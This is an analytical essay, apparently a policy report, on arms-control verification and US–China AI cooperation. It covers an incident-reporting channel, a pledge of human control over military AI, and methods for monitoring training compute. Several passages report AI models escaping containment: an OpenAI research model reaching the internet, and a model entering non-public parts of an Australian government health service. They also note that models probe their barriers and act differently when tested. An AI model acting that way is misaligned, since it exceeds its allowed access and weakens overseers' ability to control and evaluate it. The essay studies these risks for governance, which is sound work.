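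Anti-satellite weapons became harder to distinguish from peaceful spacecraft over time. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could usually work out what each was for. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armies and businesses depended on satellites. Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the American Space Shuttle as a possible weapon. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that the necessary inspections could reveal too much. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

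The overall pattern is persuasive, but Vaynman and Volpe's classification involves judgement. Although industry uses chemistry everywhere, they place chemical technology among those with few uses because armies use chemical weapons narrowly. They describe biological weapons in much the same way but place modern biotechnology among the technologies with many uses. Classifying the two differently helps their theory, since the treaty banning chemical weapons has inspectors and the one banning biological weapons has none.

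### Ways to limit what inspectors learn

Managed access lets the host protect secrets during a visit while still answering the inspectors' question. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which allows challenge inspections almost anywhere, a host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. In 1984, the US Defense Secretary's office wanted unimpeded access to all government sites, but the Joint Chiefs, the State Department and the intelligence agencies opposed a rule that would open unrelated secret sites to the Soviet Union. No state demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so there is little record of how well this form of managed access works.

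Treaties can also restrict where and when inspectors work. After the Korean War, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry. The INF Treaty ended its inspections after 13 years, partly so that neither side could watch the other's bases indefinitely.

A cover that protects a secret can also hide a violation. Suppose full access gives a 50 per cent chance of detection and causes the host a loss of 6. If covers reduce the loss to 1.5 and the chance of detection to 40 per cent, a deal becomes possible. If they reduce the chance of detection to 30 per cent, the host is safe but an opportunist will cheat.

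An information barrier is meant to protect secrets without weakening the check. A machine takes the sensitive measurement but shows the inspectors only the answer they need. The X-ray scanner at the gate of the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk was an early step towards such a barrier. The plant made the permitted SS-25 missile, whose first stage was identical to that of the banned SS-20. American engineers designed the scanner to image the second stage, where the two missiles differed, through the closed canister. The inspectors still saw an image, and Soviet officials later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than the two sides had agreed.

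Even a machine that shows only yes or no can reveal too much if inspectors may change the question. Suppose a component weighs between 0 and 16 kilograms, and inspectors may ask whether it is heavier than any figure they choose. They can ask about 8 kilograms, then 4 or 12, and so on, and find the weight to within a kilogram in four questions. The two sides therefore have to fix the question in advance. Both also need to be able to trust the machine, because the host could have rigged it to give false results and the inspectors could have hidden a recorder inside.

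Daley argues that the host should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. But a rival can store harmless-looking data and analyse it years later with better tools, or combine it with satellite images and other intelligence. The host has to guess what those methods might reveal, so it may refuse access that would be safe today.

A third-party inspector could instead see everything and tell the rival only whether the host is complying. This works only if the host expects the inspector to keep the rest secret. In the severe case above, the harm is 24d² if the rival learns everything the inspector sees. If the host puts the chance of a leak at one in four, the expected harm falls to 6d², and a deal is possible at any d from about 33 to 58 per cent. If the host puts the chance above three in four, no deal is possible. The inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations,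 but once the CIA had penetrated their teams, Saddam had good reason to expect a leak.

### What confidence-building measures keep secret

Most confidence-building measures reveal much less than inspection does, because the state taking part decides what to disclose. In the terms used above, this means c is usually close to zero. A hotline carries only the messages that leaders choose to send. Under the 1972 naval agreement, each crew could see for itself whether the other was breaking the rules, without anyone entering a foreign port. A calendar of exercises reveals more, but a government can leave out its secret programmes.

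In return, the parties give up most of the extra detection that inspectors would provide. If satellites alone have a 20 per cent chance of catching a secret build-up in time, a hotline does not raise that chance, which is well short of the one third needed to deter an opportunist. A declaration adds little unless other evidence can contradict it.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when a technology is too hard to inspect, governments might do better to agree on conduct than on capabilities. A rival can observe what a state does with a weapon without knowing how the weapon works or how many the state has. But the rival sees a violation only after the damage is done. This may be tolerable if the violation is a dangerous manoeuvre that the two navies can discuss at their next meeting, but much less so if the first visible use of a weapon could decide a war.

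The choice between light and intrusive monitoring also depends on what rivals already expect of each other. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that political upheaval inside a state often makes them possible by leaving its rival less sure what to expect. States that had relied on informal understandings then add light reporting as a precaution, which is a small burden. States that had expected to be cheated may now risk an agreement, but only with intensive monitoring. If Vaynman is right, many lightly monitored agreements have lasted partly because their members saw little temptation to cheat, so their record is a poor guide to how light monitoring would work between rivals who expect deception.

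## Confidence-building measures for AI between the United States and China

Hotlines and rules of conduct expose few secrets, so researchers began proposing them for AI well before the United States and China were ready to discuss limits. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an incidents agreement for autonomous military systems, modelled on the 1972 naval agreement. The captain of a crewed ship that comes too close can signal his intentions, but if an uncrewed boat does so, the other side cannot tell whether a commander ordered the manoeuvre or the software made a mistake. With agreed rules, programmers would at least know how their boats should behave. Horowitz and Scharre also proposed marking autonomous vehicles, keeping them out of certain areas, and keeping nuclear launch decisions under strict human control.

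In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on general-purpose AI models. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) published the results in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. Private companies build most of these models, so several proposals depended on companies publishing what a model can do and how they tested it, sharing incident reports, and helping each other look for ways to make a model misbehave. The workshop also considered hotlines between governments.

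The two governments have since agreed to versions of the hotline and the pledge on nuclear weapons, but they have not announced an incidents agreement for autonomous systems.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, according to Fudan University, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Washington saw the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing saw them as part of a wider effort to steady relations, like earlier talks on climate.

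In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks then lapsed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that neither the channel nor the State Department post that had helped run it survived the change of administration in Washington. Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that more than two years passed without another official dialogue.

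President Donald Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's Commerce Ministry says the first session took place in September, during the eighth round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for a channel for reporting AI incidents in meetings with Chinese officials that month. On 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced the channel and a regular dialogue.

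The dialogue's next session was due in November. Bessent expected the two sides to discuss how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but there appears to be no public account of a separate AI session by early December.

The two leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AI will compete with tariffs for their time, because their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

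### Two versions of the agreement

The White House set out the September agreement in a fact sheet, which is quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Xinhua published the Chinese version in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two versions agree on the main points, but the governments have described the arrangement and its place in wider policy differently.

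| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Global rules | Dialogue must not lead to global governance | The United Nations should be the main channel |
| Human control, Shenzhen | Humans involved in military decisions | AI always under human control |

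Someone will have to decide whether a fault in ordinary military software belongs in the channel, and the American name could support a narrower answer than the Chinese one. The difference in names may not matter much, though, since Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general and the White House said both leaders had agreed to the term, although the Chinese text does not use it.

The two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ more. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese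 account does not mention military decisions or present Xi's remark as a joint commitment.

China may have agreed to what Bessent described and left it out of its own account. But if a Chinese weapon later acted without human approval, the United States could not cite a Chinese statement ruling this out. A joint text would at least have given both governments the same wording to cite in a dispute.

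### How the incident channel might work

Neither government has defined an AI incident. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan. That threshold would be hard to apply in the first hours, when nobody knows how far a problem has spread. It would also require one government to judge what the other would find threatening.

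Definitions based on observable events would be easier to use, because staff could recognise the events before they understood the cause. The governments could agree, for example, to report any AI system that enters a computer network in the other country without permission, or that copies itself to machines its developer does not control.

Officials would also need to know which communication line to use, since the two militaries have separately promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. If a software fault sent a drone across a border, officials might lose time deciding whether it was a military crisis or an AI incident.

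Public statements do not identify the channel's staff or specify what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Whoever answers an alert needs enough technical knowledge to understand it and enough authority to act on it. The Chinese staff who answered the military hotline lacked that authority.

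The government sending a message may also lack the facts. Suppose Chinese engineers find a strange program inside a power company's network and ask Washington about it. The American official on duty might not know whether it came from a runaway model or an American intelligence operation, and the intelligence agencies might not want to tell him. If he calls it an accident and turns out to be wrong, Beijing will have little reason to believe the next message.

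Bessent wants each government to notify the other swiftly, but private companies train the leading American models. A warning might have to pass from an engineer to managers, then to officials in Washington, then to officials in Beijing, who would have to find whoever runs the affected computers. The existing military hotline's procedure would be too slow, because a program can spread across a network in minutes.

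The governments could deal with this by splitting the message in two. The first, due within an hour or so, would list the systems that might be affected and what their operators should look for. The second could explain the cause once engineers had worked it out. The recipient should also have to acknowledge the first message, a step the 1963 hotline agreement did not require.

Both messages could leave out most of what a government wants to hide. The operator of an affected network needs to know when the incident happened, which addresses the model contacted and whether the model is still running, but not how it works or was trained. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow cited by EconoTimes, similarly thinks cooperation might begin with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

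However, even a short notice reveals something. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argue the renewed talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a good reason for Washington to take part, but Chinese officials can see it too and may disclose less.

### Why a government might stay silent

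Reporting an accident is useful mainly when the other side might mistake it for an attack. Let m be the chance that it does so if it hears nothing, and H the harm that would follow. Let r be the chance that a notice prevents the mistake, which requires the other side to read it in time and believe it. If the notice gives away secrets worth c, the government gains by reporting when

m × r × H > c.

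Suppose H is 100 and c is 3, in the same units.

| Incident | m | r | Gain from reporting | Worth reporting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model enters a rival's network; rival tends to believe notices | 20% | 50% | 10 | Yes |
| The same incident; rival rarely believes notices | 20% | 10% | 2 | No |
| Model escapes its restrictions but does nothing a rival would see | 1% | 50% | 0.5 | No |

The second row is discouraging because a channel is supposed to help rivals that distrust each other. If Beijing will probably treat an American notice as a cover story, Washington has less reason to send one. The governments could improve r with regular tests and practice exercises, but these would show only that a message gets through, and the recipient would still have to decide whether it is true.

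A government that received notice of an AI accident would have reason to doubt it, since the sender could launch an attack and report it as an accident. If AI systems carried out 100 intrusions, 90 deliberate and ten accidental, and governments reported nine of the accidents but also falsely reported nine of the attacks as accidents, half of the notices would be false.

A notice sent before the victim has found the intrusion is much easier to believe than an apology sent after the victim has traced the attack to its source. A government that has attacked a network normally wants to keep the intrusion hidden, so it would be unlikely to report it first. The notice could also include enough detail for the victim to remove the program.

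The last row of the table, accidents inside a laboratory, is a gap in the channel. These accidents may be the best early warning that developers are losing control of their models, but a government that uses the channel to avoid misunderstandings has almost no reason to report them, because the rival is unlikely to see them.

A government might report an AI accident to its rival if it thought the warning could prevent a worse one abroad. A runaway Chinese model could also harm the United States, so Washington has some interest in helping Chinese developers avoid repeating an American mistake. But the warning could also help them catch up. An agreed duty to report would make hiding an accident riskier, because the other government could discover it and would then have found a clear breach. Until the two governments agree on what counts as an incident, neither can show that the other should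 have reported one.

### OpenAI's pause as a test

On 20 September 2026 OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, and it resumed on 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's most advanced training now has no live internet connection, and its strongest models continually test the barriers meant to contain them.

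The incident channel did not yet exist when the pause began. Bessent was discussing it with Chinese officials that weekend, and the pause lasted through Xi's visit.

Whether the United States would have had to report OpenAI's pause depended on the definition of a reportable incident. Under the American proposal to cover national security threats, officials could reasonably have decided that limited access followed by a prompt shutdown did not qualify. A rule about entering foreign networks would have applied only if the model had reached one in China. If the rule had covered any model that got past its developer's barriers, the United States would have had to report the pause.

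A useful notice to Beijing might have included when the model was online, which addresses it had contacted and whether OpenAI had stopped it. Chinese network operators could then have checked for traces of the model. Chinese AI companies might also have looked for similar weaknesses in their own barriers, especially if the notice included how the model had got out.

That explanation would have been the most useful part for safety but also the most dangerous to share, because a flaw that lets a model escape OpenAI's systems might also let a spy in. Beijing would also have learned that a leading American company had halted its most advanced work, perhaps before OpenAI knew how long the halt would last. An opportunistic government could have used the time to try to catch up, though it would not have gained much in eleven days.

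Beijing would have learned little about American intentions from OpenAI's pause, because OpenAI is a company and stopped training to fix a problem of its own. The pause did not show whether other American companies were still training, or whether Washington would accept a limit if China did. Chinese officials could not even have confirmed from a notice that the training had stopped.

OpenAI later published its own account of the pause. When a company is willing to publish such an account, a government channel mainly adds speed and perhaps some technical details that the company would leave out. The channel would be more valuable for accidents that a company or government preferred to keep quiet, but they would have the least incentive to use it in those cases.

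An earlier OpenAI incident would have suited the channel better. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen records tied to individual patients.

If the service had been Chinese, its operators might have found an intruder coming from American computers and assumed that the United States was spying. Almost any sensible definition would cover such a case. With a prompt notice, they could have known where to look and had something to check against their own records. They would still have had to decide whether OpenAI's model had got in by accident, but with more information than the intrusion alone provided.

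### What these measures reveal about intentions

An opportunist government can use the channel as honestly as a willing one, because neither wants a malfunctioning model to start a war. Cooperation on accidents is therefore poor evidence that a government would refrain from building a more powerful model.

A government would reveal more by reporting something costly that its rival had not discovered. Suppose Washington puts the chance that China is willing at 0.4, and expects a willing China to report such an accident half the time and an opportunist China one time in five. If China reports it, the chance that it is willing rises to

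(0.4 × 0.5) ÷ (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63.

This would take Washington past the threshold of one half in the earlier game. The result depends on the two types behaving quite differently, and an opportunist that understood the calculation might report a few accidents to improve its reputation. Still, the result suggests that the other side would learn more from the first voluntary report of an embarrassing accident than from the agreement to open the channel.

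China also has American chip policy to consider. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. He also said that competition would not affect the agreement on human control, according to AsiaOne.

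Bessent's position is coherent, since rivals can compete over chips and still agree to prevent accidents. But Chinese officials will probably judge American intentions more by the chip restrictions than by the hotline, because the restrictions cost American companies sales and a hotline costs almost nothing. The restrictions also slow Chinese developers without slowing American ones, which is what a state trying to race ahead alone would want.

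American restrictions on China's access to chips do not prove that the United States is an opportunist, because a state willing to accept restraint would also impose them if it feared Chinese AI. Beijing cannot easily tell the two motives apart, and the dialogue helps little unless American officials explain what would lead them to relax the restrictions.

Trump has also rejected global rules for AI, warning that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, welcomed dialogue with China in September but said it must not "drift toward global governance". This position is compatible with the incident channel, since a hotline does not require global rules, but it makes the channel harder to present as a first step towards something stronger.

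Trump might accept a limit between the two countries while refusing a wider system of global governance. China's preference for the United Nations is an equally poor guide to whether it would accept such a limit. China may believe that AI needs rules with broad support, or it may want a forum where other countries will help it constrain the American lead. Both governments can support cooperation in general while favouring the version that requires the fewest concessions from them.

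### A pledge of human control

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and no major operation should begin without a human. The first version would cover an armed drone choosing a single target, but the others perhaps would not. The last would allow a general to order an offensive and let AI choose every target in it.

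Neither government has explained how the pledge will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The details matter because a person can be involved without having much control. If a system recommends 600 targets in ten hours and one officer has to approve them all, he has a minute for each. He might reject the obvious mistakes but could not investigate many of the other targets.

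A rival watching from outside could see a drone strike but not whether an officer had approved it. The same drone could wait for approval or fire without it, depending on its software, and its owner could change the setting during a war. Even a visitor who saw the approval screen in peacetime could not be sure it would still be there when fighting began.

The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is just as hard to check, but leaders have stronger reasons of their own to keep it, since few presidents would want a machine to start a nuclear war without them. This makes the pledge more believable, but it also makes keeping it weak evidence of how a government regards its rival. The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warnings that lead to it. A president could keep the pledge and still order retaliation because an AI system mistook a satellite launch for a missile attack.

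Armed forces have more reason to break the pledge with conventional weapons. If one side's drones can react in a second while the other side's wait ten seconds for a human, the slower side may lose its drones. Each military might prefer that both keep humans in charge but fear that the other will remove them first.

The pledge could still affect what the two militaries do. Officers who want to keep humans in charge can cite it when a colleague proposes a faster system. American and Chinese officials can also use the dialogue to ask what counts as a major action. If they agreed on an answer, they could write it into training manuals and show each other the text. That would clarify what each side had promised, but neither could tell whether the other's weapons complied with it.

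## Verifying limits on AI development

Outsiders cannot tell whether an officer approved a drone strike, but they have a better chance of noticing when a country trains an advanced AI model. Training takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and the chips need buildings, electricity and cooling. Many proposed AI agreements therefore limit or monitor training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model.

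Daley describes a demanding version of such an agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let monitors follow it. The agreement would not cap model size, so both countries could keep developing AI, but each would have warning of what the other was about to train.

AI companies, cloud providers and other operators of large computing clusters would have to keep records that they could not alter without leaving traces. A technical body run by both governments would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for a visit if they did not match. Daley expects governments to want the warning these checks would give only if they doubt that a lead in AI would last, because a government that hopes for a permanent lead would rather surprise its rival.

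### How much a cheat would have to hide

The compute threshold determines how large a secret site has to be to break the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI development. Four of them cap training compute, at levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The strictest, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would also require monitoring from 10²² operations.

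Researchers often measure the size of a computing site in H100s, a unit named after an Nvidia AI chip. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach three possible thresholds, assuming that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful training operations a second and draws about a kilowatt, including cooling.

| Site, in H100s | Power | What shows from outside | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
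| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |

A violator could exceed 10²⁴ operations in a month at a site that looks like an ordinary commercial building, but exceeding 10²⁷ within a year would require a site that satellites should find.

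### Finding the chips

The two countries would begin by declaring how many AI chips they have and where. Inspectors could visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. They would judge whether the declarations were complete by comparing them with known chip sales.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings for only 15 per cent. They expect that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If each were as fast as an H100, they could together perform 10²⁷ operations in about a month. A single site holding them all would draw a gigawatt and be very hard to hide, but the owners could spread the chips over a hundred smaller sites.

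New chips are easier to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the essential lithography machines. Inspectors could count chips as they left these few factories, much as Americans once watched the gate at Votkinsk. If this worked, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

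That search would be the weakest part of the system. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. With so few small sites in the sample, 10 megawatts is only a rough guide to the smallest site the program can detect. Electricity records are of limited help because aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw large amounts of power around the clock. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines.

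These results are for sites whose owners were not trying to hide them. A government that wanted to hide its chips could put them inside a factory that already used a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Intelligence agencies may do better than researchers who rely on public data, but they do not publish what they can find.

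### Checking what known chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must check that operators are not using them for an undeclared run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. An operator lists everything its chips have done, inspectors confirm the list, and both then work out whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a forbidden run.

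The method becomes much harder to apply as the threshold falls. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year. At the rate assumed above, a run of 10²⁷ operations takes almost 700 million of them, so inspectors would detect it even with rough accounts. A run of 10²⁵ takes about 7 million, or 0.8 per cent of the year's total, so the operator could hide it if inspectors left 1 per cent of the site's chip-hours unexplained.

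Inspectors could confirm a declared training run by repeating parts of it. During the run, the developer would save copies of the model at intervals and send the inspectors a hash of each copy. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file but does not reveal its contents. The inspectors would later choose an interval, start from the copy saved at its beginning and repeat the training. If the result did not match the copy saved at the end of the interval, the record would be wrong.

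This check requires running the model on a computer that both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart consider hard to achieve. A developer might also prepare code and data that pass the test while concealing the run's purpose, and researchers do not yet have reliable ways to detect this.

Another method monitors the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that hashes all the data going in and out and records the time. If inspectors later question a declared task, the operator has to show that the task would have produced the same traffic. The inspectors do not need to trust the chips inside the data centre, and they keep only the hashes unless they ask for more. The hashes are only raw evidence, so inspectors would still need a way to judge whether the declared tasks were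 allowed.

Operators could also try to split a run between sites. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a calculation that training BLOOM, an open model, could in theory have looked like 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. Each cloud provider would see only a small job, so the joint body would have to compare records from all of them. Companies have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters using computers on different continents, and in one case the computers exchanged results only every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether the largest models can be trained this way.

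As one remedy, Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry a model's answers to its users but not the much larger flow of data that training normally needs. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code. However, better methods of distributed training would weaken this limit too.

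### Whether rivals can trust the equipment

Rivals may distrust the monitoring devices themselves, a problem that missile inspectors rarely had. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so China could suspect that a security feature on a chip also let Washington spy through the chip or switch it off. The United States would have similar doubts about a Chinese device in its own data centres.

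Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that the rivals could design the device together and make each side justify every choice. If they could not work together, each could build its own security processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A hidden flaw in one processor would then be of little use unless the other had it too.

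Factories could still produce faulty devices, deliberately or not. Aarne and Petrie propose taking one device in a thousand apart for detailed testing. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, testers would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one, but if there were only ten, the chance would be 1 per cent. This difference matters because a secret training run would need a large number of compromised devices, while a single one might be enough to steal a powerful model.

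### Whistleblowers and interviews

A large secret project also needs staff, whom inspectors could interview, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Governments could offer rewards and asylum to anyone who reports a violation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

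Suppose each person who knows about a secret training run has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. If 500 people know, someone will almost certainly report it that year. If 50 know, the chance is about 40 per cent. A government could reduce the risk by choosing loyal staff. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of scientists for about fifteen years before Pasechnik defected. A government could also have AI agents do more of the work. If only ten people had to know, the chance of a report would be about 10 per cent.

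### Six layers and their readiness

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) combine these methods into six layers in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Their study covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They think any one layer, if complete, could verify compliance by itself, and that using several would protect against the failure of one.

| Layer | What it offers | State of readiness in 2026 |
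|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Detailed logs of what each chip did | Commercial versions exist; versions that could resist a government need research |
| Taps on the links between chips | A check on declared work, even with older chips | Needs research |
| Power meters and other sensors | A check that declared work accounts for total use | Meters exist; the analysis needs research |
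| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of hidden sites or false records | Ready |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts to follow up | Ready, but lie detection is unreliable |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the rival's consent | In use |

The layers are less independent than they look. If three layers each had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation and their failures were unrelated, together they would have a 66 per cent chance. But the first three layers work only on chips fitted with the equipment. A government that hid 10,000 older chips before signing could escape all three, leaving only informants and intelligence agencies to find them.

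Ansari graded 20 hardware methods for governing AI and found that some of those a treaty would most need are among the least developed. Companies already keep billing records and meter electricity, and inspectors could visit data centres now. But Ansari cites an estimate that a tamper-resistant counter inside the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop. It would then take another four years to reach enough chips. If work began in December 2026, the counter would be ready for a treaty some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

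Today's chips count their operations, but the counters are for finding faults, and an owner who controls a chip's basic software could falsify the counts. Programs that classify a chip's activity have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but on computers whose users were not trying to disguise their activity.

Scher and Thiergart argue that governments need not wait for better verification devices, because inspectors with enough physical access could do much of what those devices would do. This is true, but the methods available now reveal the most about the inspected site. Inspectors who walk through a building and read its logs learn more than they would from a counter that reported a single number.

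The two countries could develop better tools before agreeing on any limit. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* identifies verification research as well suited to joint work. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*. In November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues concluded in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that practical arrangements still need more research, testing and contact with governments and industry.

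### Progress that leaves little trace

Even perfect monitoring of large training runs would miss progress from better algorithms. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so the models that fall below a fixed compute threshold become more capable each year.

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train now would take 3.7 × 10²³ after three years, well below the strictest training limit in the four proposals. A cheat who now needs 10,000 H100s for a month would then need about 370. Governments could lower the threshold, but they would have to monitor many more sites, including some too small for satellites to recognise.

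Developers can also improve a model after its main training. Ansari notes that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with further training, usually takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute. A model may also solve harder problems when it has more computing time for each answer. Daley therefore regards a training threshold as a useful warning sign for now, but not a lasting measure of what a country's AI can do.

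Governments could try to restrict the research itself, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would. In a separate paper, Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with such a ban and cites a study of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers made about half of these advances with less computing power than eight H100s. Most people don't own that much hardware, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

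However, ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large models, so researchers who wanted to push the frontier would also need larger tests. Inspectors could look for stolen or secret ideas in those tests. Scher suggests that an AI program review the code for every large training run and flag unfamiliar methods, without showing the code to the inspectors. A team could still invent a better algorithm on hidden chips but would have trouble using it on monitored ones.

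Inspectors could also test new models. If a model were much more capable than its declared compute and known methods could explain, they would have reason to investigate. But they cannot test a model that a government keeps secret, and researchers are not yet good at predicting a model's capabilities from its compute and methods. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

AI development also depends on scarce researchers. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier today, few enough for governments to keep track of the most important ones. A legal ban on such research would also deter many of them. Scher guesses that it would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

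This advantage may not last, because AI systems are taking over more of the research. A government could copy an AI system that is good at research onto hidden chips, then use those chips both to generate ideas and to run experiments. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for this reason. A ban that governments could enforce fairly well while research depends on people might later become much harder to verify, even if nobody built a larger data centre.

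### How fear of spying and doubt about compliance feed each other

Monitors confirming the size of a training run may ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, when they are in use and what software they run. The answers could also show a rival how quickly the monitored country can assemble computing power and which sites do military work. Daley argues that this familiar trade-off between transparency and security can become a loop.

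Suppose an American company sends the joint body hourly records of chip use. Chinese analysts might combine these with job advertisements, satellite images and published papers to work out when the company's next model will be ready. The company fears this and persuades Washington to send monthly totals instead. Chinese officials can no longer rule out a short secret run, and opponents of the agreement in Beijing say it cannot be verified. To satisfy them, China asks to put inspectors in the building, which gives the company more to fear than the hourly records did.

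Advances in AI can increase both the risk of giving monitors access and the demand for that access. Better analysis helps monitors find violations in limited data, but it also helps them discover secrets in the same data. New training methods create new ways to cheat, which critics can cite when they ask for more access.

The loop will not necessarily destroy an agreement. Suppose each new inspection adds 10 points of certainty, and the host responds by withholding data worth 5 points. The monitors still gain 5 points, so they need twice as many inspections as they expected. If the host withholds data worth 12 points, each inspection leaves the monitors 2 points less certain, and they would do better to stop requesting inspections.

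Fear of spying can also lead a government to demand less strict verification, as it did when the United States dropped its demand for "anytime, anywhere" inspections under the INF Treaty. But a government that thinks one secret training run could give its rival a decisive lead will be much less willing to compromise.

Daley's main remedy is filterability, which means designing a monitoring system to separate information about compliance from all other information. Experiments have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work across a whole agreement against a determined government.

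Daley also wants scientists from both countries to test how well each method detects cheating and how much it reveals, before their governments settle on negotiating positions. A group of seismologists and other experts did similar work for the nuclear test ban, but took two decades. AI experts would have to work in much shorter cycles, because the systems they were testing would soon be out of date.

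### A response window that shrinks

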